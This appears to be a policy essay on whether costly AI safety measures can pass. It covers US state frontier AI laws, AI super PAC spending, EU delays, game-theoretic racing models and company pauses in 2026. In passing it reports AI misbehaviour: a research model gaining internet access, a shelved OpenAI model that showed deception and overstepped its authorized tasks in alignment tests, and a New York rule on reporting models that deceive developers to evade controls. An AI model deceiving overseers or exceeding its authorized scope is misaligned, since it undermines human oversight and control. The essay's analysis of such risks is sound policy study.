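According to the essay, the number of members has also doubled about every 5.5 months since early 2023, when it was "a handful." These figures are inconsistent. Growing from four or five members to 40 in about 40 months takes a little over three doublings, or roughly one a year. Doubling every 5.5 months would have increased the number about 150-fold. Perhaps the faster rate describes only the recent past. At one doubling a year, a majority of Congress would not have discussed the subject until about 2029, and discussion is only the first step in the sequence.

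The higher a plan's safety tax, the further along the sequence its supporters need to be. A legislator at Level 0 might vote for published safety frameworks because they have a low safety tax and sound sensible. A law that halted frontier training would need many more people at Level 3, since voting for it would make enemies. There is therefore good reason to expect measures with low safety taxes to pass first, as long as somebody at Level 2 introduces them.

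According to the essay, most policymakers are stuck near the beginning because nobody has had a serious conversation with them about catastrophic risk. Its author estimates that at least a third of the policymakers they met in international forums were not even at Level 0. This is one person's impression, and the essay points out that its author runs an organization that holds such conversations for a living. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has a different explanation. He found that many people in global policy circles had heard of AGI and dismissed it, partly because they saw it as an American imperialist idea. If he is right, holding more of these conversations would achieve less.

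Policymakers also hear little about loss of control from civil society. The essay reports a search of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI. The string "cyber" appeared in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. Exact matching misses submissions that use other words. A reader who looked for the idea instead found loss-of-control concerns in about 7 percent of the submissions, still far fewer than brought up cybersecurity.

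### Lobbying and campaign money

Companies get more chances than anyone else to make their case to officials in private. The CeSIA essay cites figures from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, on the 97 meetings about AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Industry had 84 of the meetings, including 10 for Google, while civil society had 12 and academics had one.

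In American elections, the two sides were much more evenly matched. Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with the candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million in the 2026 cycle, most of it before November, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The two main networks were Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws, and Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Each had one arm for each party.

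| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic ($20 million to a related nonprofit) |
| Spending by all groups on its side, to June 2026 | $22 million | Nearly $28 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million against | About $15 million for |
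| Record in primaries by summer | 25 of 28 candidates won, 1 lost, 2 still to vote | Won all but one of 11 races |

Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) is the main source for the details of the backers and the Bores race, and WYSU (2026) is the source for Anthropic's contribution. Fortune (2026) gives the totals to June, and CNBC gives the primary results. The totals are surprising because Leading the Future had raised more than $75 million by then, but it was saving its money. At the end of June it still had $31.5 million after transferring $20 million to its affiliates, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

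Both networks' impressive primary records are weak evidence of their influence, because a group can get a good record by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. The race in which they directly opposed each other is more informative. Alex Bores, a New York legislator and coauthor of the state's RAISE Act on frontier AI, ran in the Democratic primary for a seat in Congress. Public First backed Bores and outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one, but he lost. Leading the Future, the industry network, spent over $8 million on the race, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also favored regulation and had campaigned on AI safety.

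In November, Leading the Future also failed in the competitive race where it spent the most. Super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." The network put most of its roughly $10 million of general election spending into safe seats. By October 26, only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to an Intercept analysis cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

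*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the AI and cryptocurrency industries' super PACs backed the losing side in nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called. They spent $74.7 million on the losing campaigns and $28.3 million on the winning ones. AI super PACs spent at most $79 million of the two industries' $250 million total, so these losses probably reflect crypto spending more than AI spending.

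The safety side's spending had a partisan slant that could make AI laws harder to pass. By late October, groups skeptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). Pro-AI groups had spread their support more evenly, with $18.5 million for Republicans and $11 million for Democrats. Democrats won Congress, but any AI law they pass before 2029 will need a Republican president's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

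### Did AI decide any votes?

Observers disagree about how much AI mattered in the November midterms. Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers influenced key races and helped Democrats win. Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. According to Stan, WIRED concluded that Leading the Future's spending had little impact.

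The pattern of defeats supports the skeptics. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, including those the pro-safety side supported. If voters had chosen candidates by their positions on AI, the pro-safety Republicans should have done better than the others. A national swing to the Democrats explains both sets of losses more simply. It may also explain Graham's loss, although South Carolina is a Republican state and her opponent made data centers an issue. A survey asking voters why they switched parties would be better evidence than either network's win-loss record.

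The industry groups can point to a long list of winners, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) notes that their candidates were always going to win these races. Spending on safe races isn't necessarily wasted, because a new member of Congress may remember who helped. Leading the Future's spokesperson told Axios in July that the group was building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions."

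Money can also influence a legislator without changing the result of an election. Anyone thinking of sponsoring a state AI bill now knows that the industry spent more than $8 million against Bores, which may discourage them whether or not the money beat him. But Bores told The Intercept that the spending raised the profile of AI as an issue. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the industry's groups changed tactics even before the election in response to a bipartisan backlash. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. If members of the new Congress agree with him, they will be less afraid to vote for a law that the industry opposes.

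## What lawmakers and voters have accepted and rejected

Between September 2025 and July 2026, California, New York and Illinois each enacted a safety law for frontier AI developers. All three laws are milder than a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, and New York's is also milder than the text its legislature first passed. This broadly supports the premise that a larger safety tax makes adoption less likely. But the most demanding of the three laws met hardly any opposition in the legislature, while a cheap and long-recommended rule on synthetic DNA stalled. In November 2026, voters also backed potentially expensive limits on data centers almost everywhere these were on the ballot.

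### California's two bills

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both of California's bills. The first, SB 1047, passed in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later, and it has been in force since January 2026. The table compares the full text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), with the duties legislative staff describe in the Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025).

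| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Must meet a legal duty of reasonable care | Developer decides what it contains, then must publish and follow it |
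| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published report on the model's risks |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to halt training and every copy it controls | No duty |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent |
| Computing providers | Must identify customers who could train such models, and be able to shut them down | No duty |
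| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Largest fine | 10 percent of the model's training compute cost, then 30 percent | $1 million |

SB 53 has none of the provisions in SB 1047 that could have kept a finished model off the market. SB 1047 would have banned the release of any model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, meaning mass casualties or, for some causes such as cyberattacks, at least $500 million in damage. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. Both bills protect employees who report dangers, but SB 53 does not protect contractors.

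SB 53's safety tax is probably tiny. The staff analysis estimates that the law costs the state in the low millions of dollars a year for its emergency services office, but it doesn't estimate the cost to developers. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* cites an official estimate for a much simpler duty, a risk assessment under California's privacy rules. That estimate was 120 hours of work at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 per business in the first year. If a frontier developer's paperwork cost a thousand times as much, the total would be $6.8 million, or 1.4 percent of revenue for the smallest company subject to all of SB 53's duties. The extra cost is lower for companies that already do the work. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic pointed out that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already had similar practices, and argued that without a law, competition could push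 them to do less.

SB 1047's tax is harder to estimate because most of it was conditional. A developer would have paid for tests, audits and lawyers even if its model was clearly safe, and might have been unable to release a dangerous model at all. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine for a model trained with $1 billion of compute could have reached $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one, and a court could have added damages.

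Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) argues that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller ones might turn out to be just as dangerous. It also objects that the bill applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions, even when the system wasn't used in a risky setting. Newsom wanted rules based on more evidence and worried about curtailing innovation, but he agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

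The complaint about size can't explain why Newsom signed SB 53, which also covers only very large models and exempts developers with lower revenue from its main duties. Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, raised the same objection to SB 53, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. But SB 53's duties were much lighter than those in the bill he had vetoed, and Newsom now had a report from experts he had appointed after the veto. *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025) credits that report with showing how to balance innovation and public safety. The report may have persuaded him, or it may have given him a respectable reason to sign a bill that cost companies less.

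SB 53 also became less costly for companies before it passed. Amendments on September 5, 2025, removed a requirement for audits from 2030, cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Newsom signed the bill 24 days later, but nobody knows what he would have done with the earlier version, so the case can't show whether lower costs help a bill pass. The business groups still opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it further. They called $1 million excessive for a possible paperwork error and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct violations.

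### New York's rewrite

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), did not require audits, but it shared SB 1047's most important feature, a ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that lawmakers rewrite it. She often uses such agreements, known as chapter amendments, instead of a veto (Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, 2025). The replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect in January 2027.

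| | As passed in June 2025 | As rewritten in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Release | Forbidden if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed, with a published report on the model's risks |
| Theft of a model | Report within 72 hours if it demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | Report within 72 hours if it results in death or injury |
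| Largest fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight | Existing agencies | A new office, paid for by large developers |

Hochul gave vagueness as her reason. In her approval memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity." An "unreasonable risk" is hard to define, but cutting the fines by nine-tenths doesn't make the obligations more specific, and Berman and Oberfield report that technology companies pressed her aggressively. An official's published reasons are useful evidence of what sounds acceptable in public, but weaker evidence of why the official made the decision.

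City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that Hochul opened negotiations with a proposal copied almost word for word from SB 53. Legislators then won back the 72-hour deadline, a duty to describe safety measures in detail and an office with broader authority than California's. They lost the release ban and the threshold based on computing costs, which would have covered startups and Chinese companies with little revenue.

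So the sponsors mostly recovered provisions that placed little burden on developers. Even the 72-hour deadline is less demanding than it looks, because the rewritten law narrows what counts as an incident. This lowers the safety tax only by providing less safety. Developers don't have to report the theft of a frontier model if nobody has yet been hurt, though they do have to report a model that deceives them to get around controls if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

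The final RAISE Act added a cost by requiring large developers to fund the new office in proportional shares. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, neither the earlier versions nor California's law included this charge. If, hypothetically, five companies split a $10 million annual budget equally, each would pay $2 million, twice the largest fine for a first violation. Yet the final law includes this charge but not the release ban. Lawmakers may find a small, predictable charge easier to impose than a rule that will probably cost nothing but could one day block a company's main product.

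New York's experience also bears on whether a modest law makes a stronger one harder to pass. California's SB 53 gave Hochul a ready-made text for weakening New York's bill, and some in the industry treated it as a ceiling, according to Alex Bores, one of the RAISE Act's sponsors. He considered New York's final law proof that SB 53 was "merely a first step." SB 53 seems to have weakened New York's bill and then given legislators a base to build on.

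### Illinois and the return of audits

Illinois went further seven months later. Its law, SB 315, has much the same disclosure duties, 72-hour deadline and fines as New York's, but it also requires an annual independent audit, which California had removed from SB 53 the previous September. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), from January 2028 each large developer must hire an auditor with technical expertise in frontier model safety, who reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and explains any failures. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report.

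This law was the most costly of the three, but it passed the Illinois House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. When Governor JB Pritzker signed it, he said that Congress and the president should have passed something similar but had been unwilling. TechNet, an industry association, objected that auditors would have to make very subjective judgments because there are no national standards for AI safety.

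The audits may have been acceptable partly because they require less than they appear to. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could follow its own safety framework, have the auditor confirm it, and still release something risky. With an audit of that kind, the company pays fees and gives up some privacy, but the audit can't stop a release. Lawmakers also delayed the audits for nearly 18 months. If METR's trend continues, the tasks AI can complete will be about 30 times as long by the time the first audits are due.

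Even so, Illinois accepted a requirement that California had dropped only ten months before, and set it to start two years earlier. This is the best evidence in the record that modest laws can lead to stronger ones. By then two other large states had similar laws, so companies already had most of the paperwork, and OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee that aligned state laws could help set a national direction. But concern about AI was also rising, and Illinois might have passed the same bill without California's example. The strictest law to survive is still far weaker than SB 1047.

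### How much five texts can prove

The state record contains five texts: SB 1047, SB 53, the two versions of the RAISE Act, and SB 315. Two banned the release of unreasonably risky models, and neither survived as written. The other three all became law. If two of the five texts had failed at random, the chance that they would be the two with release bans would have been 1 in 10.

That calculation overstates the evidence, because the five cases aren't independent. New York's second text replaced its first and borrowed heavily from SB 53, and Illinois modeled its law on both states' laws. The bills also differ in much more than cost. SB 1047 would have created a new regulator and put duties on cloud companies, and either provision could have drawn opposition however little the bill cost. A release ban is also vaguer than a duty to publish, so either Hochul's complaint about specificity or the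 premise about cost could explain the same result.

The politics also changed between the cases. In his 2024 veto message, Newsom pointed to guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was developing. A year later, he cited the absence of national standards in his signing message as a reason for California to act. Hochul signed the RAISE Act a week after President Trump issued an order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). It is therefore hard to tell from this record whether the later bills became law because they were less burdensome or because the timing was better.

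Both legislatures that considered a release ban passed it, and in both cases the governor was the obstacle. This pattern is less open to the doubts above. A bill's sponsors need to know how much of a burden the most reluctant person with a veto will accept, which can be far less than a majority of legislators would. A cleaner test would be a recorded vote on an amendment that removed only the release ban.

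### Europe's delays

The European Union adopted much more expensive rules in 2024 and later reconsidered some of them. Its AI Act has one set of duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices, and another for developers of general-purpose models. The high-risk duties include documentation, human oversight and formal checks before a product goes on sale. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and a year later for products such as medical devices.

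In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, would set new final deadlines of December 2027 and August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months. It would also reduce paperwork for some mid-sized companies and end businesses' duty to make sure their staff understand AI. The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. That is more a practical problem than an objection to cost, though the package was also part of a wider effort to reduce regulation of European business.

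The Commission left the main duties on general-purpose models in place. These duties, which had applied since August 2025, require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide revenue, or $300 million for a company with revenue of $10 billion, which is far larger than the American fines. The EU gave ordinary businesses more time but kept frontier developers on the original schedule.

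One explanation is that the frontier duties cost little to follow, regardless of the fine for breaking them. Another is that they fall on a handful of mostly American companies, while the high-risk rules affect thousands of European employers, banks and manufacturers. The European case supports the first premise in one important way, because it shows that an expensive requirement can be weakened or delayed after a legislature has adopted it.

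### A proposed ban in Congress

The American proposal that would require the greatest sacrifices is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Developers would lose their most important future products, and the public would lose or wait longer for any benefits from them. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill would criminalize existing AI systems.

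The bill has not passed, but this is almost no evidence about the effect of cost, because only a few percent of the bills introduced in Congress become law. If an inexpensive bill had a 3 percent chance of passing and a ban had none, the inexpensive bill would still fail 97 percent of the time, almost as often as the ban. Congress hasn't passed an inexpensive equivalent of SB 53 either.

In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI systems that build better AI, a priority for the new Congress that meets in January 2027. That would still be a very large safety tax for frontier developers, who increasingly rely on AI for their own research. But it suggests that even a sponsor of the broadest ban sees an advantage in asking for less. The broad bill could also help the narrower proposal by making it look moderate.

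### A cheap rule that stalled

Screening orders for synthetic DNA costs less than almost any other measure in this debate. A company that makes DNA compares each order with a list of dangerous sequences and checks who is buying. Many of the largest suppliers already do this voluntarily, and the US government has published guidance on it since 2010. A law would mainly affect suppliers that skip the checks, so those that already screen would have a commercial reason to support it.

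The federal government has moved toward requiring screening for purchases by researchers it funds, but it has not imposed a general mandate. A 2024 White House framework would have made federally funded researchers buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and his AI Action Plan that July again called for federally funded institutions to use suppliers that screen. The CeSIA essay on political will reports that screening was still not mandatory in mid-2026. Funding conditions would also not cover buyers who spend no federal money, and a would-be attacker could easily be one of them.

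Screening had a low cost, expert support and a place in the president's own plan, but these weren't enough. The frontier laws, by contrast, each had sponsors who spent months negotiating for them. Few legislators probably expect to gain or lose votes over screening DNA orders, and nobody would notice an attack that screening prevented. The case doesn't contradict the limited claim that a lower cost improves a proposal's odds, but it suggests that cutting the cost of a neglected proposal even further may be a waste of effort.

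### When somebody else pays

On November 3, 2026, by contrast, voters sided against data centers in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted across 10 states. The measures involved various restrictions on construction. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Such limits can be costly because a town gives up construction work and tax revenue, and a developer has to build elsewhere, perhaps later and at a higher price.

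Most people voting on these measures would have lost little from the restrictions. The higher bills, water use and pollution that opponents object to fall on the neighbors, while customers everywhere benefit from the computing. Residents may therefore have seen the restriction as a saving. The results provide little evidence of whether voters would accept a safety tax that fell on them, such as a more expensive AI service or a later medical treatment.

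They do suggest that the total cost of a measure can be a poor guide to its chances. What should matter more to the people deciding is the part they bear themselves:

local cost = total cost × share that falls on the people deciding

A measure that costs less in total can cost the voters who decide on it more. In a hypothetical example, a $1 billion measure places 2 percent of its cost, or $20 million, on the community that votes on it. A $100 million measure places 60 percent of its cost on that community, or $60 million, which is three times as much.

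The legal record fits this idea fairly well. Newsom opened his argument against SB 1047 by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so much of any damage to the industry would have fallen on his own state. Illinois, which passed the most demanding of the three laws, has at most a share of the other 18. The EU gave its own businesses more time but kept the original schedule for developers, most of them foreign.

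The size of the burden still matters. California did regulate its own companies once the duties were light enough, as the first premise predicts but a theory based only on who bears the burden would not. New York has fewer leading developers to protect than California, yet its governor also insisted on removing the release ban. Companies can lobby in states where they employ few people, and a governor with national ambitions may care about businesses elsewhere. Both factors appear to matter, but the five texts and few other cases can't establish which is stronger.

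If support for a measure depends on who bears the burden, burdensome measures should be hardest to pass at the national level. A town can block a data center and still use AI that runs in the next county. A state can set rules for companies based in another state. A national government that slows down its own frontier developers has far fewer outsiders to shift the burden to, and its citizens would also worry about falling behind another country. A slowdown or pause would need a national law, so the success of local restrictions is a weak reason to expect either.

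## What companies and rival countries are willing to pay

When a developer slows down for safety, it alone loses sales and falls behind its competitors, while everyone benefits from the lower risk of disaster. So a company can care a good deal about safety and still accept a smaller safety tax than it would want the whole industry to accept.

A company may also be reluctant to slow down for safety because it distrusts its rivals. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) imagines a company that sees an 80 percent chance of things going well if it builds advanced AI quickly itself, but only 60 percent if a rival does. That company would expect dropping out of the race to make a good outcome less likely. Several companies can believe this about each other at once, though they can't all be right.

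### A model of competing developers

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a mathematical model of developers that compete for a single prize. Each one buys computing power at a price r and splits it between performance and safety:

performance: p = B × X_p^β

safety: s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the amounts of computing power used for performance and safety, and A and B measure how productively the developer uses each. The exponents α and β determine how fast output grows with computing power. At 0.5, for example, a developer needs four times the computing power to double its output. The most important number is θ, which describes how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If θ is 0, a powerful system is no harder to make safe than a weak one. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the safety that a given amount of safety computing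 produces.

A developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of everyone's total performance. Its safety level s gives the odds that it won't cause a disaster, so an s of 9 means nine chances in ten. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, whoever wins. The chance σ that nobody does is therefore all the individual chances multiplied together. With the prize worth 1, a developer's expected payoff is

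σ × q − (1 − σ) × d − r × (X_s + X_p)

where d is its own loss in a disaster. Spending on performance raises q, which the developer takes from its rivals. Spending on safety raises σ, which its rivals enjoy too without paying for it.

The main result is that, when developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β and less likely if θ is smaller. If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by c, its safety level s changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, doubling the computing power multiplies s by 1.19 if θ is 0.5, but by 0.84 if θ is 1.5, which lowers odds of nine to one against disaster to about 7.6 to one. The developer could make up for this by moving more of its budget to safety, but competition keeps it from moving enough.

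A high θ corresponds to the rising part of Cotton-Barratt's safety tax curve, where each gain in capability needs a larger gain in safety. If frontier AI is now on that part of the curve, falling computing costs will raise risk even if no company becomes more reckless.

Jensen and colleagues also found that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete, which leaves it free to be careful. A modest subsidy can make disaster more likely, since the others may cut corners to keep up. In a plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen concludes that changing prices alone isn't an especially promising way to improve safety, and that a discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

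The three researchers tested these claims numerically at many settings but did not prove them. In the model, developers choose only once, and the prize doesn't grow with performance. If a better system is worth more even without a rival, a subsidized leader has less reason to relax.

### A tax that neither company would pay alone

A simpler version with invented numbers shows the effect of a shared rule. Two companies compete for a prize worth $100 billion. A company that accepts a safety tax has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster that destroys the prize for both, and a company that refuses it has a 15 percent chance. If they make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one accepts the tax, its product is weaker or later, and it wins 40 percent of the time. The table gives the expected value to one company.

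| | Rival cuts corners | Rival pays the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Company cuts corners | $36.1 billion | $48.5 billion |
| Company pays the tax | $32.3 billion | $45.1 billion |

Each company does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does, so both do. The chance of disaster is then 28 percent, and each company's expected value is $36.1 billion (0.5 × 0.85 × 0.85 × $100 billion). If a rule stops both from cutting corners, the chance of disaster falls to 10 percent and each company's expected value rises to $45.1 billion. Each would accept the rule even if complying also cost it up to $9 billion in cash.

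A company would accept a small enough safety tax without a rule requiring it. Suppose the company takes precautions while a careless rival doesn't, and this lowers its chance of winning only to 45 percent. It would then expect $36.3 billion, slightly more than it gets by cutting corners. If its chance fell below about 44.7 percent, it would stop taking the precautions. Under a common rule, both companies have the same handicap, so each still wins half the time, however large the tax.

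The company would also pay the original tax, whatever its rival did, if a disaster would cost it more than a further $45 billion, for instance through lawsuits. Legal liability can therefore partly substitute for a common rule, but only up to the point where the company goes bankrupt.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks careful companies recover part of what they lose by being careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible practices attract staff, and companies that lose recruits then copy those practices. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. In the example, being careful would be worthwhile if new recruits brought the careful company's chance of winning back up from 40 to 45 percent. But the evidence is Amodei's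 own account, and the practices that impress recruits may not be the ones that prevent disasters.

### How much one company's restraint achieves

Li Gan has put figures on the difference between acting alone and acting together. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), he extends his model of a single laboratory to three competing companies. At full speed, the 18 months from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts carry a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. (The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.)

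| Who slows down | Share of computing power they give to capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 75% |
| One company, moderately | 10% | 68% |
| One company, almost completely | 0.06% | 57% |
| All three, moderately | 10% | 52% |
| All three, for at most 12 extra months | 7.7% | 47% |
| All three, as far as suits them jointly | 0.06% | 6% |

In this model, a one-year delay that binds everyone reduces risk more than one company almost giving up capability research. When one company does that, its rivals slow down a little, from 50 to 35 percent, but risk falls only 27 percent as much as it would if all three companies did the same.

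Companies racing each other accept less delay than they would together, mostly because each fears losing the prize. A racing company refuses further delay once a month's delay by the whole industry would cut the 75 percent chance by less than about 2 percentage points. If the companies decided jointly, they would accept the month's delay even if it cut the chance by less than a tenth of a point.

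These figures illustrate a mechanism and aren't forecasts. Gan assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, then set the strength of competition to produce that result. Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals and the companies' revenue from customers. When Gan starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, coordination still brings it down to about 4 percent, but the fear of losing the prize explains less of the gap.

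A voluntary pledge to slow down fails in Gan's model, because each company would gain by speeding up again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful. Their two firms can change speed at any moment and respond to each other, whereas Gan's companies choose one speed and keep it. A disaster ends both firms' profits, and it becomes more likely as the leading firm gets further ahead of a steadily improving standard of safety.

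When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing can't last, because a firm does better by pausing even if its rival keeps racing. In between, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Public commitments might matter a great deal in that middle range. But restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their best models for a while, since a firm that cheats can build a large lead before anyone reacts.

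### What companies gave up in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both paid some safety tax on their own in the autumn of 2026.

| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due for release in October | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

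OpenAI paused for eleven days in September after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI," according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). They had a reason to stress the sacrifice, because they were asking rivals to accept limits in the same essay. Even if all progress had stopped during the pause, METR's trend implies that the length of task AI can complete would be only about 7 percent shorter than otherwise.

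Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost more money. OpenAI had already paid to train the model, and a frontier model earns much of its income in the few months before competitors match it. Reuters reported in September that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The reported problems included deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. Customers would dislike those problems too, so some of the money may have gone to ordinary quality control. The next Astra model came out only about a month after the planned date.

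Anthropic's delay was the longest of the three, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Both descriptions can be right, because delaying one company's next product by weeks may slow the field as a whole by only days.

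As part of the delay, Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that push the frontier to projects such as alignment (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). That may turn out to be the larger sacrifice, since those people are no longer making models more capable.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on news of the delay, according to Reuters, cited in Parekh (2026). Investors may have thought the delay was too small to matter, or that it would head off stricter regulation, but one morning's trading isn't enough to tell which. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic gave up nothing by delaying, because it might have just finished one round of pretraining and needed its computers for the later stages. A third replied that faking a delay would be egregious and that a whistleblower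 would probably expose it.

It is hard to tell whether competitors gained. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down within about two months of each other, so neither can have gained much on the other. Any company that did not slow down would have gained a little on both. A better test would compare each company's release dates and large customers before and after its delay.

Anthropic's earlier decision to delay its first Claude model looks more like a loss. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said the company held the model back for about six months in 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI then became the best-known name in the business. It might have done so anyway, but careful companies fear losing ground to a rival in this way.

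Competition has also weakened safety promises. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety pledge and cited its rivals as a reason not to delay risky models on its own, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*. Months later, it delayed one anyway. The 2026 record fits the two-company example fairly well, because companies accepted safety taxes small enough that they wouldn't lose the race. No company has offered anything close to the 51 months that Gan's joint optimum would add.

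### Proposals for shared limits

A company loses less by slowing down if its rivals slow down too, so company leaders have asked for common rules. In September 2026, Amodei called for slower capability gains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* so that safety work could keep up. Altman replied that pacing didn't mean stopping, and backed independent auditors and shared standards, as Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

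The first joint result was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed on September 29. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In his model, audits that raised every company's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent. The chance would fall further if the companies didn't respond to the added safety by racing faster.

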